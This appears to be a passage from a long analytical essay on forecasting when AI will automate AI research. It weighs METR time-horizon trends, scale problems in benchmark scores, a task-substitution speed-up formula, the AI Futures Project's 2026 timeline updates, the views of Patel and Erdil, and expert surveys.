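| One working year, real horizon always 33 times shorter | early 2030 |
| One working year, real horizon 33 times shorter now and doubling half as fast | spring 2033 |

Tripling the threshold delays the date by only six months, while halving the pace of progress on real work delays it by more than three years. Two forecasters can therefore agree about every point on METR's chart and still differ by nearly five years, mostly because they disagree about that pace, for which the evidence is weakest.

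### Scores that rank but don't measure

Gregory Lewis, who compares the Epoch Capabilities Index to IQ, thinks forecasts run into trouble at the first step, because scores usually show which of two models is better but not how much better. If one pupil gets six out of ten on a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be silly to say 50% better. We need to know these distances to draw a trend line, because "steady progress" means that each improvement is as large as the last.

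Suppose the best models of three successive years score 10, 20 and 30, and a forecaster thinks that a score of 60 would be enough for research. A straight line reaches 60 in three more years. Another evaluator reports the squares of the same scores, which are 100, 400 and 900, with a threshold of 3,600. The models are in the same order and the threshold is the same level of performance, but a straight line through the last two points now reaches the threshold in 5.4 years.

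Time horizons have this problem too, even though hours are a real unit. Lewis found that a model's horizon doubles for about every six percentage points added to the share of METR's tasks it completes, so steady gains in that share appear as roughly exponential growth in hours. If hours measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (just under five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about twelve) would be a bigger advance than all the progress in AI before it, which hardly anyone believes.

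Lewis also suspects that the 2024 acceleration in both the Epoch index and METR's time horizons may be partly an artefact. Newer tasks in both seem to separate strong models from slightly weaker ones more sharply, so the same improvement produces a bigger jump. If so, the agreement between the two measures would not confirm the acceleration, because both would share the same error.

This objection is most damaging to forecasts that extrapolate far in units nobody can interpret. Over short extrapolations, most reasonable scales give similar dates. Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad, because what a company will pay for a better model at least shows what the improvement is worth to it.

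### From uneven automation to speed

The fourth step is difficult because models will probably automate some research tasks long before others. The formula applied to METR's fine-tuning trial has a general version for any number of tasks:

*U* = (Σ *w* *s*^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

Each task took a share *w* of researchers' time before AI and is now *s* times as fast. Σ is the sum over all tasks. σ is the ease of substitution, for which the earlier version used *s*, and not the S-shaped function. As before, people divide their time in the best way.

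Suppose three quarters of the work becomes ten times faster and the rest doesn't change. If no task can replace another (σ near 0), a project that took one unit of time now takes 0.75/10 + 0.25 = 0.325 units, so research is 3.08 times as fast. The speed-up is larger when tasks can replace one another more easily.

| How easily tasks substitute | Three quarters of the work 10 times faster | Three quarters 100 times faster | Time spent on the unchanged quarter, in the 10-times case |
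| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| σ near 0 | 3.08 | 3.88 | 77% |
| σ = 0.5 | 4.21 | 9.47 | 51% |
| σ near 1 | 5.62 | 31.6 | 25% |

With σ near 0, even infinitely fast help with three quarters of the work would make research only four times as fast. With σ at 0.5 the limit is 16 times, and at 1 there is no limit. Nobody has good estimates of σ for AI research, but the last column suggests that it could be estimated from how researchers spend their time. If they end up spending most of it on whatever AI can't do, σ is probably low. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how researchers divide their time, and these records would help estimate σ.

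Limited computing power can lower all three speed-ups. Suppose people work for only half of a project's duration and spend the other half waiting for experiments to run. If AI doesn't shorten the waiting, the speed-ups in the first column fall to 1.51, 1.62 and 1.70. The choice of σ then hardly matters, because waiting takes up most of the remaining time. This assumption is somewhat pessimistic, since a good AI researcher would also find experiments that need less computing power or make them run faster.

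The example also shows why speeding up AI progress by a given factor is more impressive than speeding up the researchers by the same factor. AI had to make the researchers 5.6 times as fast to make the whole project 1.7 times as fast.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes a detailed model and updates it every few months. The model first forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version did this by extending the trend in METR's time horizons until it reached a threshold.

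In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Among other changes, it cut the required horizon, at 80% success, from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

By August, the forecasters had lost some confidence in this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would. People also disagreed strongly about whether horizons grow faster than exponentially as computing power and algorithms improve, which can greatly affect the forecast. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes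 infinite after 36 months, so the method gives a date for even an impossibly high threshold.

Lifland and colleagues therefore added two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, and preferred the second. They subtract 1 from the uplift, so that no help counts as zero, and assume the remainder doubles at regular intervals. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, the remainder is 0.5. If it doubles every six months, they will be twice as fast in six months, three times as fast in a year and five times as fast in 18 months.

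Uplift seems a better proxy than a time horizon because it comes from the work being forecast and has a meaning outside the test. But much of the data comes from employees' own estimates, which tend to be too high. A forecast based on uplift also still needs a threshold, which is the uplift at which a company would give up its engineers.

### The November update

METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the forecast a lot. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from it that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

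They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development down much. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of this before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They used several methods to date the AI researcher:

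| Method | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Employees' estimates of uplift keep growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| The level of automation at Anthropic keeps rising | late 2027 |
| Each point on the Epoch index keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson of AI improving AI | some time in 2027 |
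| The full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold effect | February 2027 |

These six forecasts give similar dates, but they are not independent. Most start from METR's assessment or Anthropic's own figures, so an error in either would affect several at once. Davidson's model also assumes that AI can keep speeding up its own improvement without more computing power.

The date based on automation at Anthropic depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that Claude "leads" over 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% six months earlier, in February. A straight line through these two points reaches 100% in early 2028. An S-shaped curve through the same points reaches 99% in mid-2027. Both projections assume that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the curve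 implies, although companies presumably automated the easiest ones first.

For the last method in the table, the forecasters ran the model many times with different values for its many uncertain settings. They normally count all the runs, but here they kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. When they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the predicted date moved later because the remaining runs had slower growth.

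Keeping the runs that fit is reasonable if the model is basically right and only its settings were uncertain. But a result to which the model gave less than a 4% chance also suggests that the model may be wrong, and if it is, the few runs that fit deserve little trust. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they thought any errors were very unlikely to change the overall picture.

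In the typical retained run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. Tests of research taste give mixed results. Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best human experts when every experiment produced a score. But the models in *TASTE* were much worse than researchers at predicting which proposals another researcher would prefer.

### Two objections from an economist's angle

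Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think that people were updating too quickly. The first objection is that faster AI research is evidence only about AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often think the last stretch depends on other things, such as collecting data in other fields, which METR's assessment doesn't cover.

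Of the four claims, this objection applies to the step from superhuman AI research to superhuman performance at everything. The AI Futures Project treats that step as another research problem, which automated researchers would solve faster than people. This may be right if the solution is a better learning algorithm, but if it requires years of recorded negotiations, surgery or factory work, even a million AI researchers might have to wait for the data.

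Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains some of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train the models, but this is different from the computing power researchers use for experiments. If Anthropic's researchers could run more experiments, less of the speed-up is due to AI, and the 1.7 used in the forecast is too high.

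### Patel's argument from mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar conclusion with hardly any modelling. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's argument begins with how quickly models went from school competitions to famous open problems. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and there is very little evidence that models can ask powerful questions or found new fields. Patel largely agrees but draws the opposite conclusion, since models solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities.

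AI research might need them even less. Mathematicians value understanding more than answers, as the Fields medallists insisted, but an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter. Trying thousands of ideas in the hope that a few work would therefore be more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

One of Patel's examples is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because important ideas behind it were already known. If many advances combine known ideas, models are well suited to finding them, since they have been trained on far more of the literature than any one person has read and don't get bored.

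This is a good argument that the lack of great new theories needn't hold AI research back. It is less convincing about cost, because testing a training method on a large model can be far more expensive than abandoning a failed proof. A company that could generate ten thousand plausible ideas a day would still have to choose which hundred to test, and the record in mathematics is little help in judging whether models could do that. The transformer example also benefits from hindsight, because in 2015 its ingredients were among many ideas that looked promising, and most of the others came to nothing.

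Patel's argument relies on an unusual form of the pace claim. Patel predicts that AI research will have the same kind of sudden jump as mathematics because the two are similar in the ways that matter. This prediction doesn't require matching a mathematics score to a level of research skill, so Patel doesn't have to choose a threshold, but it makes "a couple of years" closer to an informed guess than a calculation.

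In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes that models are less productive because they lack some basic learning abilities. Patel has argued for well over a year that people are wrong to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work. The two positions are compatible, because AI research may be unusually easy to automate. But they make the forecast depend more on the step from AI research to every other field.

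### Why Erdil expects a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is a recorded conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo, who disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving AI with fixed computing power and roughly fixed data until they have made perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks this is 10–20% likely within three years, and Kokotajlo thinks it is over 50% likely.

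Automating research isn't enough to cause such an explosion. Improvements usually get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so everything depends on whether AI researchers get better faster than the problems get harder. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months:

- If each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, five doublings take about 20 months, and in theory an unlimited number would take 30.
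- If each takes 25% more time than the last, five doublings take just over four years, and progress keeps slowing down.

Both cases could begin with a burst of progress when AI first takes over research, so faster progress in 2026 is limited evidence about which case we are in. Erdil thinks the evidence so far doesn't justify high confidence in the first case. Kokotajlo replies that AI companies seem close to fully automating research, probably in 2027, and that AI's current weaknesses, such as needing huge amounts of data to learn, will mostly disappear as progress accelerates.

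Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which involved changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower. On this view, very intelligent AI would be one of many changes that have to happen at once. This is a stronger reason to expect the economy to transform slowly than to expect AI research to progress slowly, because AI research happens inside a few companies that can reorganise quickly.

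The two forecasts are closer than their dates suggest, because Kokotajlo's 2027 date is for automating AI research and Erdil's 2040 date is for automating everything. When both were asked whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. Moving from 20% to 50% requires evidence that is four times as likely if this will happen as if it won't. A year of clear results on whether automated research keeps accelerating could easily provide that evidence.

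One weakness of Erdil's position is that a long median is hard to test in the meantime. Erdil did make predictions for 2027, including AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots to fold laundry at about human speed. But Kokotajlo would expect these too, so they don't distinguish well between the two views.

### What experts say when asked

Surveys skip the four steps and ask experts for a date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes the largest recent survey, whose results Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2025. The survey's median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. The median for full automation of labour was 2116, down from 2164.

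Survey respondents' forecasts leave 69 years between machines that do every task better than people and machines that do every job, a gap that is hard to explain even if companies adopt the machines slowly. Rewording a question can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Many respondents probably had no worked-out model behind their numbers, and they answered well before the results of 2026. The surveys are better evidence that experts have moved towards earlier dates than of what the date is. Prediction markets and models based on computing power have also moved towards earlier dates, with central estimates in the 2030s.

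Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a path on which models become good at programming and then gradually take over research. One said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine-learning research, which is close to the level claim.

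Of the 25 people interviewed, 15 distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of these thought the real difficulty was recognising which ideas were good. Computing power came up as a limit in 11 interviews. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers see unreleased models, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join those companies. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, so the proportions may not be typical of the field.

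According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. The report gives AI speeding up AI research as one possible cause of dramatic acceleration, but doesn't give a date.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, though someone who took their "six months" to mean 6 to 18 months would have done quite well. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were too low.

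Time horizons allow a more exact comparison. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues thought that a 40-hour horizon might be five doublings away and that "you can put it on a calendar". Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had just put the doubling time at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. Five doublings would take until mid-2028 at the historical rate and mid-2027 at the 2025 rate. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of about a working week, though it used new tasks for which most human completion times were estimates. Even the faster rate was therefore probably too slow.

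Some errors went the other way. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. That didn't happen, although the trend was about 50% faster than before. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026 then proved too low. People who adjusted to recent results were sometimes wrong in one direction and then in the other within a year or so.

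Kokotajlo has one of the longest forecasting records. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and found that the technical forecasts held up while those about politics and culture mostly didn't. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into models that write notes to themselves and then into agents, and he was right about the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024.

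His dates for automation have been less stable. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later, as can happen when a distribution has a long tail. So they weren't predicting that 2027 was more likely than not. The group moved its forecasts to earlier dates three times in 2026, first in April, then slightly in August and by much more in November. Three revisions in the same direction could be a coincidence or a sign that the group had been adjusting too slowly.

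These records are good evidence about who can predict AI capabilities over a year or two, but weaker evidence about who can predict the automation of research, because most scored forecasts were about benchmarks, products and computing power. Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking how well calibrated people are.

Scoring the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 may also be difficult. The outcome depends on whether a company would give up its AI systems or its human researchers if it had to lose one, and no company is likely to test this. Outsiders would need a substitute, such as a trial lasting several months that compares a human team working without AI to a team of only AI agents, with the same computing power for both.
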